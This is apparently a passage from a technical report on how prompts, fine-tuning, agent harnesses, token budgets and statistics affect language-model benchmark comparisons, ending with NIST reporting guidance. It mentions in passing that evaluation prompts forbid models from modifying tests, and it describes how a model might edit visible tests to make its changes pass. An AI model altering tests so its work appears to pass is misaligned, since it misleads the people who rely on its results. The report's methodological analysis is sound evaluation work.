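Tuning a prompt can't fully make up for some models having had more practice than others at the kind of task in a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt therefore proposed fine-tuning every model on the same examples of that kind of task before the test, without using the test questions.

The researchers found that, for the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned all 56 models, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples to prepare them for GSM8K. The gaps shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than the newer ones.

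In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether practice could create such a gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to about half a point. The procedure can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

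Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on each benchmark's training set with three different learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and tested it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks agreed. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76 per cent of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

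Fine-tuning might erase real differences between models, so better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this concern. They also ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which requires no benchmark. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The fine-tuned rankings therefore seem to reflect something the models already had. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), which are closer to what most people use. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of problems such as fine-tuning failing to help over a fifth of the models, so their results describe tasks on which the method works.

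The method measures potential, meaning how well a model does after adaptation. The public leaderboard LM-Harmony, which uses this method, compares ordinary rankings to preferring a weak student who crammed over a stronger one who came unprepared. The comparison suits a company that will fine-tune a model on its own data, but one that will use the model as it comes should choose whichever performs best without adaptation.

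The method might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game between developers who can train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing its strategy alone. When the evaluator tunes every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks models by their underlying quality. Developers gain less from training for the test before release if the evaluator will give every model the same training anyway.

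One weakness is that someone has to choose the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Many benchmarks have no training set, and some have an unsuitable one. For example, MMLU tests knowledge, but its training set consists mostly of reading-comprehension questions.

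Wang and Heckel suggest a method that needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then answers the test questions many times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common one. This second stage doesn't use the correct answers. Changing the solved example changed accuracy by less than a point. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and accuracy was almost the same on both.

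They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. When all the models received the same preparation, the average gap nearly disappeared, though models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

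A version that needs less compute leaves the model itself unchanged. In a post for the AI company Aleph Alpha, Selen Erkan describes training only ten lists of numbers, which go in front of each question in place of a written instruction. This takes 80 training steps, or about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The result is something like a tuned prompt that nobody had to write, and it is easy to give every model the same amount of training.

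All of these methods need access that providers of closed models rarely give. An outside evaluator can't put learned numbers into a model that accepts only text, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. They argue that these providers should change this. Until they do, an evaluator comparing leading commercial models can give them practice only through the prompt, with a clear description of the format and perhaps a few solved examples. That is far less practice than thousands of training questions, and the examples may lower some reasoning models' scores.

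## Comparing agents: effort instructions, tools and budgets

Most of the tests discussed so far end with a single reply. In an agent test, the model acts many times before its work is scored, and it usually decides when to stop. The prompt and the harness's tools and limits can all change that decision.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agent test, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a real problem with it, such as a bug report. It has to change the code to fix the problem, and tests it hasn't seen then check the fix.

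The model works in a loop. It writes a command, for example to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses the whole conversation so far to choose its next command. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit.

Suppose a model always stops after its first repair, which works on half of the tasks, so it scores 50%. An instruction to test every repair before stopping might let it catch and fix 40% of its failures, which would raise its score to 70%. A second model always tests its repairs and scores 65% with or without the instruction. It therefore leads by 15 points without the instruction and trails by 5 with it.

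Emphatic wording can raise an agent's score because an agent that follows an instruction to keep going will run more commands. It can't raise scores this way on short questions, such as multiple-choice ones, where a threat or a tip gives the model nothing new to do.

### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a developer guide to the company's 2025 model, recommends putting three reminders in agent prompts. The first tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. The second tells it to look things up with its tools when it is unsure: "do NOT guess or make up an answer". The optional third reminder says the model "MUST plan extensively" before each tool call and reflect on the results of earlier calls.

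OpenAI says these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%", but doesn't say whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. GPT-4.1 solved 55 per cent of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If the reminders were the only change, it would have solved about 35 per cent without them on the first reading and about 46 per cent on the second. OpenAI's launch announcement marks gains in points with "%abs" and the guide doesn't, which is weak evidence for the second reading. Even the smaller gain, about nine points, would exceed almost any average effect of threats and tips on question tests.

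OpenAI also reports that asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4 per cent. Persistence and tool use therefore probably produced most of the gain, though OpenAI gives no separate figures for them. It also gives no score for the same reminders in ordinary type, so the result does not show that the capitals helped.

The full prompt behind OpenAI's best score is even more emphatic. It tells the model to "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem" and calls insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode". It also gives practical help by setting out an eight-step method, mentioning that there are hidden tests, and stating in capitals that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. A programmer with a real bug often can't promise that. As with the sentence that helped Claude 2.1, part of the prompt is true because of how the test was built.

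OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* warns that performance on this benchmark is "highly dependent on the prompts and tools used". It reports a score of 54.6 per cent, which excludes 23 problems that would not run on the company's computers. The score would be 52.1 per cent if all 23 counted as failures and 56.7 per cent if they all counted as successes.

The same announcement gives 33.2 per cent for the older GPT-4o, 21.4 points lower. OpenAI describes its set-up for GPT-4.1 but doesn't say whether GPT-4o got the same reminders. If GPT-4o didn't get them, and if they raised GPT-4.1's score by 20 points, the two models would have scored almost the same without them.

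### "Ideally more than 100 times"

Anthropic announced a score of 77.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a 2025 model. The figure is an average over ten runs of all 500 problems. The model had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote a "minor prompt addition" that told the model to use tools "as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

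Anthropic doesn't give a score without the addition, so the addition's effect is unknown. It could be small if the model already ran many commands and wrote tests. The instruction to write tests is also advice about method, so it could help even if the number of tool calls stayed the same.

Few users would ask for 100 tool calls to fix one bug, partly because of the cost. The model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so the total tokens processed grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step run processes about 2.6 million tokens and a 100-step run about 10.1 million. Providers charge much less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored, but long runs remain expensive.

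Anthropic also raised the score to 82.0 per cent, 4.8 points above the main result, in a "high compute" test. It had the model try each problem several times, discarded the repairs that broke visible tests, and used another model to choose among the rest.

Anthropic also changed prompts on τ2-bench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent for a simulated customer. It added instructions aimed at Claude's known failures. In the telecom part, it also changed the simulated customer's prompt, because customers were ending conversations incorrectly. Changing the customer's prompt may well have fixed a fault in the test, but a rival model tested with the original prompt would have taken a slightly different test.

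### One harness for every model

The SWE-bench team runs a separate comparison in which every model uses the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent. The model gets a command line and no other tools. The team says it doesn't tune the configuration to raise scores and makes only general fixes and clarifications to the prompt.

Even this harness has changed. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's written text, while in version 2 the model sends them through its provider's tool-calling feature. The team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A model that often made formatting mistakes in version 1 could score higher in version 2 without having changed.

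Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a somewhat more detailed shared set-up. The prompt describes the problem, the code, the available tools and the token budget, and instructs each model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the visible tests to match, then fail because the hidden tests still use the old name.

Epoch AI's harness tells the model how many tokens it has left after every turn. The limits are 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones, and a model that exceeds either must submit the work it has done so far. Epoch AI says that models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. An instruction to persist could therefore help, since models usually have tokens left to use. With a much lower limit, the same instruction could lower a score by encouraging the model to keep exploring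 until its budget ran out.

Even a shared harness requires choices that may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI provides a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, arguing that other developers often adopt these formats. This is a reasonable compromise, but a model trained on neither format could be at a disadvantage.

In February 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to its harness, test environments and token limits, and scores improved significantly. It retested important models and now shows only the new results by default. Anyone who compared an old model's score from before the changes with a new model's score from after them would have credited the new model with gains that came from the changes.

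The size of such effects differs between models. In its review of benchmarking problems, Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone made a difference of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware had a smaller effect in a test by Anthropic engineers, who ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of computer memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline amount.

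### Forgetting the plan after every move

The largest harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) attributed the low scores of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official harness.

After each move, that harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

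OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarises the model's earlier work when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The scores compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so they measure efficiency as well as success.

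The benchmark's organisers later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, as described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Their standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The native harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores on a set of unpublished games and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Native harness |
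|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the native one, partly because scores there were already close to 100. Two evaluators who each studied reasoning effort in a different one of these harnesses would have reached very different conclusions about its effect.

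In this test, the runs at maximum effort cost the least in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves.

### Shared or native?

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) argues for a shared harness because a difference in two models' scores may reflect either their ability or how well each works with its harness. If every developer brings its own harness, the results don't distinguish a better model from better software around it. For its own test, ARC Prize adds the argument that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface and decide for itself what to write down.

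The argument for native harnesses is that a generic one can remove something the model normally relies on. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so their users never encounter the model that lost its plan after every move. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because native harnesses raise its scores, but the experiment supports the argument.

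OpenAI doesn't use native harnesses for everything. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 release announcement, describes a generic harness for comparing models' harmful mistakes in computer use, built from tools that both OpenAI and Anthropic support. OpenAI left out the extra safety checks in its own products "for a fair comparison", which was sensible because it wanted to compare the models' own behaviour. With one of those checks switched on, Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent.

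As with prompts, the choice of harness should depend on the claim being tested. A company that will buy a model along with its developer's coding tool should test them together, while a researcher comparing training methods should use the same harness for every model. An assessor trying to find the most a model can do should try its native harness and any others that might work better, with the same elicitation budget for each model.

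ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them, which also shows how much each model depends on its harness. OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra is less clear. It lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9 per cent for Astra, 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, but only Astra's score used the native harness, which OpenAI discloses in a footnote. Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard harness is the better comparison with the other two. Astra is still far ahead on that score, but it leads Opus 5 by about 33 points instead of 70.

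More capable models may need less help from a harness on some tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. But tools still made a large difference on other work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi relays that Fable 5 scored 29.8 per cent on a test with 100 real PDF documents, against 24.9 for GPT-5.5. An internal harness raised Fable 5's score to 72.7 per cent, and tools for running Python raised it to 87.6. The five-point lead over GPT-5.5 is small next to either gain, so it is weak evidence of which model would do better with good tools.

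### One sentence about calling a tool

Changing a whole harness alters many things at once, whereas *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single sentence. The researchers had small open models answer factual questions, first from memory and then with an answer supplied by a tool. They controlled the tool's answer, so they knew whether it was right.

The prompt included a sentence stating that the model could not call the tool again, which is unrelated to the tool's reliability. When Varlamov and colleagues removed this sentence, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced its own wrong answer with the tool's correct one fell by 9.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 13.8). When the tool was wrong, the model kept its own correct answer about as often as before.

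The sentence may have encouraged the model to answer with what it had instead of trying another call, but the experiment doesn't test this. It measures how a model uses one result, not how many steps it takes, so it can't explain the gains from OpenAI's reminders. It does show that evaluators can't assume procedural sentences have no effect.

In a preliminary test in the same study, the way the software asked for a tool call had an even larger effect. Llama followed the call protocol in 99.2 per cent of cases when the software named the tool and enforced the required format, but in only 32.8 per cent when the model could choose freely, mostly because it filled in the call incorrectly. Qwen2.5-7B did equally well either way. When the software enforced the format but still left Llama free to choose, its rate returned to 99.2 per cent. In a longer agent test, these formatting errors could look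 like an inability to do the task.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers' footnotes now give many of the details readers need, but the scores they accompany often come from different conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that each score in its GPT-6 Astra release was the highest the model achieved at any effort setting. The most effort doesn't always produce the best score. Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort in the native harness, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports in a correction that the model did best on the Vending-Bench test at high rather than maximum effort.

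Picking the best setting after seeing the scores lets luck inflate the result, just as picking the best of 16 prompts does. If six settings were equally good, with a true score of 50 per cent on 500 tasks, the highest result would be about 2.8 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the setting in advance or publishing the score at every setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at their top settings, including their cost per task. The cost is a necessary part of the result because each company's top setting can use a different amount of computing.

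OpenAI also disclosed that it gave Astra a special instruction for FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether code meets the standards of well-kept software projects. It told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes, and described the goal as "clean, mergeable code". According to OpenAI, the text resembles part of the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and nobody optimised it for the benchmark. The score is therefore a fair guide to Codex. But the instruction also gives the model information about what the benchmark rewards, and OpenAI mentions it only for Astra. On the main version of the test, Astra scored 53.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 and Fable 5 scored 53.5, so an effect of a fraction of a point could change the order.

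*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its November 2026 models, still suggests telling the model to "persist until you've completed the task", and says that higher reasoning effort can help it carry on through the final checks. The newer wording is more careful than the 2025 prompt, telling the model to ask before irreversible or destructive actions and to make sure it has permission for what it does. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would give no credit for this caution and might penalise it.

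According to the same guide, GPT-6.2 models place the general instructions after the user's input if the tester sends them through a certain field, so unchanged testing software may produce a prompt in a different order. If the software edits earlier parts of a conversation, the model can lose its saved reasoning, and its answers may get worse. The guide also tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they move older software to these models, so a rule that every model must run at temperature zero is no longer practical.

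With recent Claude models, a tester also has to check which model answered. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry. Most evaluators used the API, where the same request produced a refusal unless the tester turned on the fallback. A tester could count such a task as a failure, accept the weaker model's answer, or exclude the task, and the three scores would support different claims.

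This affected a comparison that OpenAI published in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Basic prices can't explain the cost difference, because both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Newsroom America and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The difference must come mainly from how many tokens each model used and how much of the input was cached, and readers can't tell either from the scores.

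### What to hold constant and what to report

The middle column below is for comparing models under the same conditions, and the last is for running each model in its native harness.

| Setting | Shared harness | Native harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Same tools, descriptions and call format | List each model's tools and any internet access |
| Turns | Same limit, high enough that few runs reach it | Report the limits and the typical number of turns |
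| Tokens | Same limits on new and cached tokens | Report both kinds, and the cost per task |
| Time and hardware | Same time limit, memory and processors | Same where possible, otherwise report them |
| Attempts | Same number, and the same way to choose between them | The same |
| Effort setting | Choose by a rule fixed in advance, such as similar cost per task | Show scores and costs at several settings |
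| Stopping instructions | Same text for every model, with a second run that leaves it out | Publish the text each product uses |
| Memory | Same rule for keeping reasoning and shortening old messages | Describe what each harness keeps |

Evaluators should also give every model the same tasks and handle refusals, fallbacks and problems that won't run in the same way for each. Models may use different amounts of the same budget, so evaluators should record how much each one used. In *Is it agentic enough?*, Hugging Face ran open models on identical hardware and measured how much work an agent needed as well as whether it succeeded.

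It also helps to record why each run ended. If a model often stops without testing its repair, an instruction to persist may raise its score considerably. If its failed runs mostly end at the token limit, the same instruction is more likely to waste money, and the evaluator should check how the model used its tokens.

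## Running, analysing and reporting the comparison

Once an evaluator has decided which settings to hold constant, the remaining job is to collect results that separate the difference between the models from the effects of the prompts. The usual way is a crossed design, in which every model answers every question under every prompt, several times. With two models, four prompts, 600 questions and five runs, that takes 24,000 replies. Suppose the scores come out like this:

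| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 | 66 | 63 |
| Model B | 56 | 68 | 59 | 65 | 62 |
| A's lead | +4 | −4 | +3 | +1 | +1 |

If a tester, to save money, gave A only Prompts 1 and 3 and B only Prompts 2 and 4, A would average 61 and B 66.5. B would seem to lead by 5.5 points, although A leads by one point over all four prompts. This would happen because both models do better with Prompts 2 and 4, which only B would have received. In a crossed design, both models get the same prompts, so this advantage cancels out.

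### Splitting a score into parts

Each of the eight scores in the table is the sum of five parts:

score = average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + error

The average is the mean of all eight scores, 62.5. The model effect is a model's mean score minus that average, which is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The prompt effect is calculated the same way for each prompt. The two scores with Prompt 1 have a mean of 58, so its effect is −4.5.

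These three parts add up to a predicted score of 62.5 + 0.5 − 4.5 = 58.5 for A with Prompt 1. A scored 60, and the extra 1.5 points combine interaction and error. The interaction is the extent to which Prompt 1 really suits A better than B. The error is luck, such as which words the model happened to pick.

The design includes repeated runs because a single run can't separate interaction from error. Suppose A's lead varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when the evaluator reruns the same prompts unchanged. That is a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. The four leads in the table have a variance of 12.7. If each came from one run, subtracting the run-to-run variance leaves about 10.4, so the choice of prompt typically moves A's lead by about 3.2 points (the square root of 10.4) on these questions.

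Repeated runs are necessary even with the temperature set to zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that replies can still vary, for instance because of how the provider groups requests into batches.

### How much four prompts can tell

A's average lead is one point. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the four leads, 3.56, divided by the square root of four, which gives about 1.8. The usual multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 1.96, but here it rises to 3.18 because four values give a poor estimate of how much the leads vary. The interval is therefore 1 ± 5.7, or from −4.7 to +6.7.

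Either model could have been reported as the clear winner, depending on the prompt. An evaluator who used only Prompt 1 would have reported that A wins by four points, and one who used only Prompt 2 would have reported the reverse.

More questions and more runs reduce the error, but if Prompt 2 really suits B, it will still suit B however many questions there are. Only more prompts reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between prompts. If the leads kept varying as much as these four, the evaluator would need about 50 prompts to measure the average lead to within one point either way.

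The interval also depends on the assumption that the four prompts are a random sample of the prompts of interest. If the evaluator drew them at random from a log of users' messages, the result applies to the users in that log. If she made up all four in an afternoon, they probably resemble each other more than real messages do, which would make the interval too narrow. A company that will only ever use these four prompts isn't sampling prompts at all. For that company, A's average lead is one point, with some uncertainty from random variation in the replies and the choice of questions.

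The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If the 600 questions happen to suit A, all four leads will be too high, and the spread between them won't reveal the error. Statisticians handle this with a mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is and splits the variation in scores between its sources. NIST recommends this approach in another publication, AI 800-3, where it applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. An evaluator with crossed data can add terms for the prompt and its interaction with the model.

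### Testing one trick on the same questions

The evaluator may only want to know whether a trick raises one model's score. Suppose the model answers 600 questions with a plain prompt and again with the trick:

| | Right with the trick | Wrong with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the plain prompt | 270 | 30 |
| Wrong with the plain prompt | 60 | 240 |

The trick fixes 60 answers and breaks 30, so the score rises from 50 to 55 per cent. McNemar's test, which Leviathan and colleagues used for repeated prompts, ignores the 510 questions where the result stayed the same. If the trick did nothing, each of the other 90 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 90 tosses of a coin. The test compares the two counts:

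(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, so chance would rarely produce a split this uneven.

The test is sensitive because it compares the prompts on the same questions. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 50 and 55 per cent as scores on two separate sets of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points and the p-value about 0.08, because one set might have been easier. With pairing, the standard error is 1.6 points. She would need about 2,000 questions for each prompt to match that with separate sets.

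The two scores alone aren't enough to run the test. A trick that fixed 180 answers and broke 150 would also raise the score from 50 to 55 per cent, but the p-value would be about 0.10. Anyone who publishes only the scores leaves readers unable to tell these cases apart. (The same test can compare two models on one prompt, by counting the questions that only A got right and those that only B did. With several runs per question, the evaluator can average the runs first and then analyse the differences question by question.)

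To claim an interaction, meaning that the trick's effect differs between models, the evaluator has to test the difference between the gains. A common mistake is to test the trick on each model separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose the trick fixes 60 answers and breaks 30 for model A, but fixes 52 and breaks 36 for model B. The p-values are about 0.002 and 0.09, so an evaluator who compared verdicts would conclude that the trick works for A and not for B. But the gains are 5.0 and 2.7 points, and the difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 2.2 if the changes in the two models are unrelated. That is hardly any evidence that the trick helps A more.

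Testing many tricks also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 tricks are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20. The trick in the example would just pass. It would fail if the evaluator had tried 50, because the threshold would then be 0.001, so a report has to mention the tricks that didn't work. The correction doesn't remove the selection bias in the winning trick's score, so the trick still has to be tested on new questions.

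### How often the best prompt changes

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of a best prompt depends on which questions an evaluator uses. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and tested them on three small open models from 2024. For each model and benchmark, they drew five random samples of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200. They ran every prompt on the same questions within each sample, then checked whether the prompts ranked in the same order across samples.

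| Model and benchmark | Rank correlation with 50 questions | Rank correlation with 200 questions | Different winners in five samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

Larger samples made the rankings much more alike, but even with 200 questions, at least three different prompts came first in every row. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt came first in each of the five samples. Du and colleagues explain that bad prompts reliably rank near the bottom, while good ones score so similarly that chance determines their order.

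The paper describes prompt rankings as more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but this is true only of Qwen, whose GSM8K scores are suspiciously low. Even with prompts chosen because they performed well, Qwen averaged 31 per cent on samples of 200 questions, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 84 per cent in tests by Widjaja and colleagues. Its score also varied between samples with a standard deviation of 16 points, when drawing different sets of 200 questions should produce only about three. Cut-off replies or faulty answer extraction could explain both the low scores and the variation, so Qwen's GSM8K results may exaggerate how unstable prompt rankings are.

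Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prompt's average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies between samples. They tested this by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. The method did better than choosing by the average alone in six of 18 set-ups, worse in four and the same in eight, which is too even a result to recommend it.

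In the McNemar example, the trick changed the result on 15 per cent of questions. If two prompts differ on that share of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly 5.5 points with 50 questions, 2.7 with 200 and 1.6 with 600. An evaluator with 200 questions can therefore only just distinguish prompts that are five points apart. She needs about 2,900 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point gap. The International Network recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before deciding how many questions to use.

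Few evaluators can spare 2,900 questions for tuning. An evaluator with fewer can discard the clearly bad prompts after 50 or 100 questions and use the rest of the tuning questions on the remaining prompts. If some are still within a few points of each other, she can treat them as tied and pick the shortest.

### Questions that rise and fall together

All these standard errors assume that the questions are independent. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested this on four benchmarks in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. (They use "prompt" to mean a benchmark question, so their paper is about the mix of questions, not their wording.) For each benchmark, they made a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, then shuffled every column. This kept each model's average but broke any link between the rows. The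 rows of the real tables resembled each other in ways that the shuffled ones did not, so models' results on different questions were correlated.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising. If some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, the real rows will look more alike than shuffled ones, even if the questions are independent draws. But when Ailem and colleagues recalculated the scores with different weights on the questions, such as less weight on those that behaved like many others, scores shifted by up to 10 per cent and models moved by up to five places out of 14. A ranking can therefore depend on how many questions of each type happen to be in the benchmark. Questions with similar meanings tended to produce similar results, although the researchers think that weaknesses shared by the models explain more of the pattern.

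When one model does better than another on whole groups of questions, treating the questions as independent understates the standard error of the difference between the models. Suppose 600 questions come in 100 groups of six, each group about one passage, and the differences between the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.2 within a group. The standard formula divides the number of questions by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, so the 600 questions are equivalent to only 300 independent ones, and the standard error is about 40 per cent larger than it would be if all 600 were independent. If a group is equally hard for both models, the difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. An evaluator can allow for the correlation by calculating one difference per passage and treating the passages as the sample.

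### NIST's draft guidance

An outsider can't do any of these calculations without data from the evaluator. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes voluntary guidance on what to share. NIST released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. No final version seems to have followed, and the International Network's guidance of July 2026 still links to the draft. In November, NIST asked for comments on a separate evaluation document, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

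Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describe what the draft asks of evaluators:

- document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it
- document the settings of the test
- give confidence intervals or standard errors with the scores
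- consider publishing results for each question as well as the totals
- release transcripts of the model's replies and actions, which the draft calls an emerging practice
- keep claims within what the test covered

The draft also discusses testing how sensitive a result is to the prompt's wording, and warns that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format that can still shift the results. This warning applies to most published confidence intervals. An interval calculated from 600 questions with Prompt 1 could exclude a win for B because it would account for chance variation in the questions and replies but not for the choice of prompt.

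The Princeton University researchers want the final version to go further. In their tests of 14 leading models, agents often coped with real faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when someone reworded a request. The researchers ask evaluators to run every task several times and report both how much the results vary and how much rewording changes them. Two agents can each succeed 70 per cent of the time even if one always fails the same three tasks in ten and the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do the same with the second because it doesn't know which tasks those will be.

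The International Network also recommends keeping the records needed to repeat a test, including full logs of the tested model and any judge, the model version, the version of the testing code and the provider. The provider matters because two companies may run the same open model differently, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. The Network considers preregistration good practice, which means writing down and approving the plan before testing the model.

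### A reporting template

The template below covers these requests and adds the information readers need to judge the prompts. It is filled in with invented details for models A and B.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which model answers school science questions better when our staff type them |
| Plan | Dated 2 May, before the first run; no changes since |
| Models | Exact version names, both from their own developers' services, tested 4 to 6 May |
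| Questions | 600 from the public test set, no exclusions |
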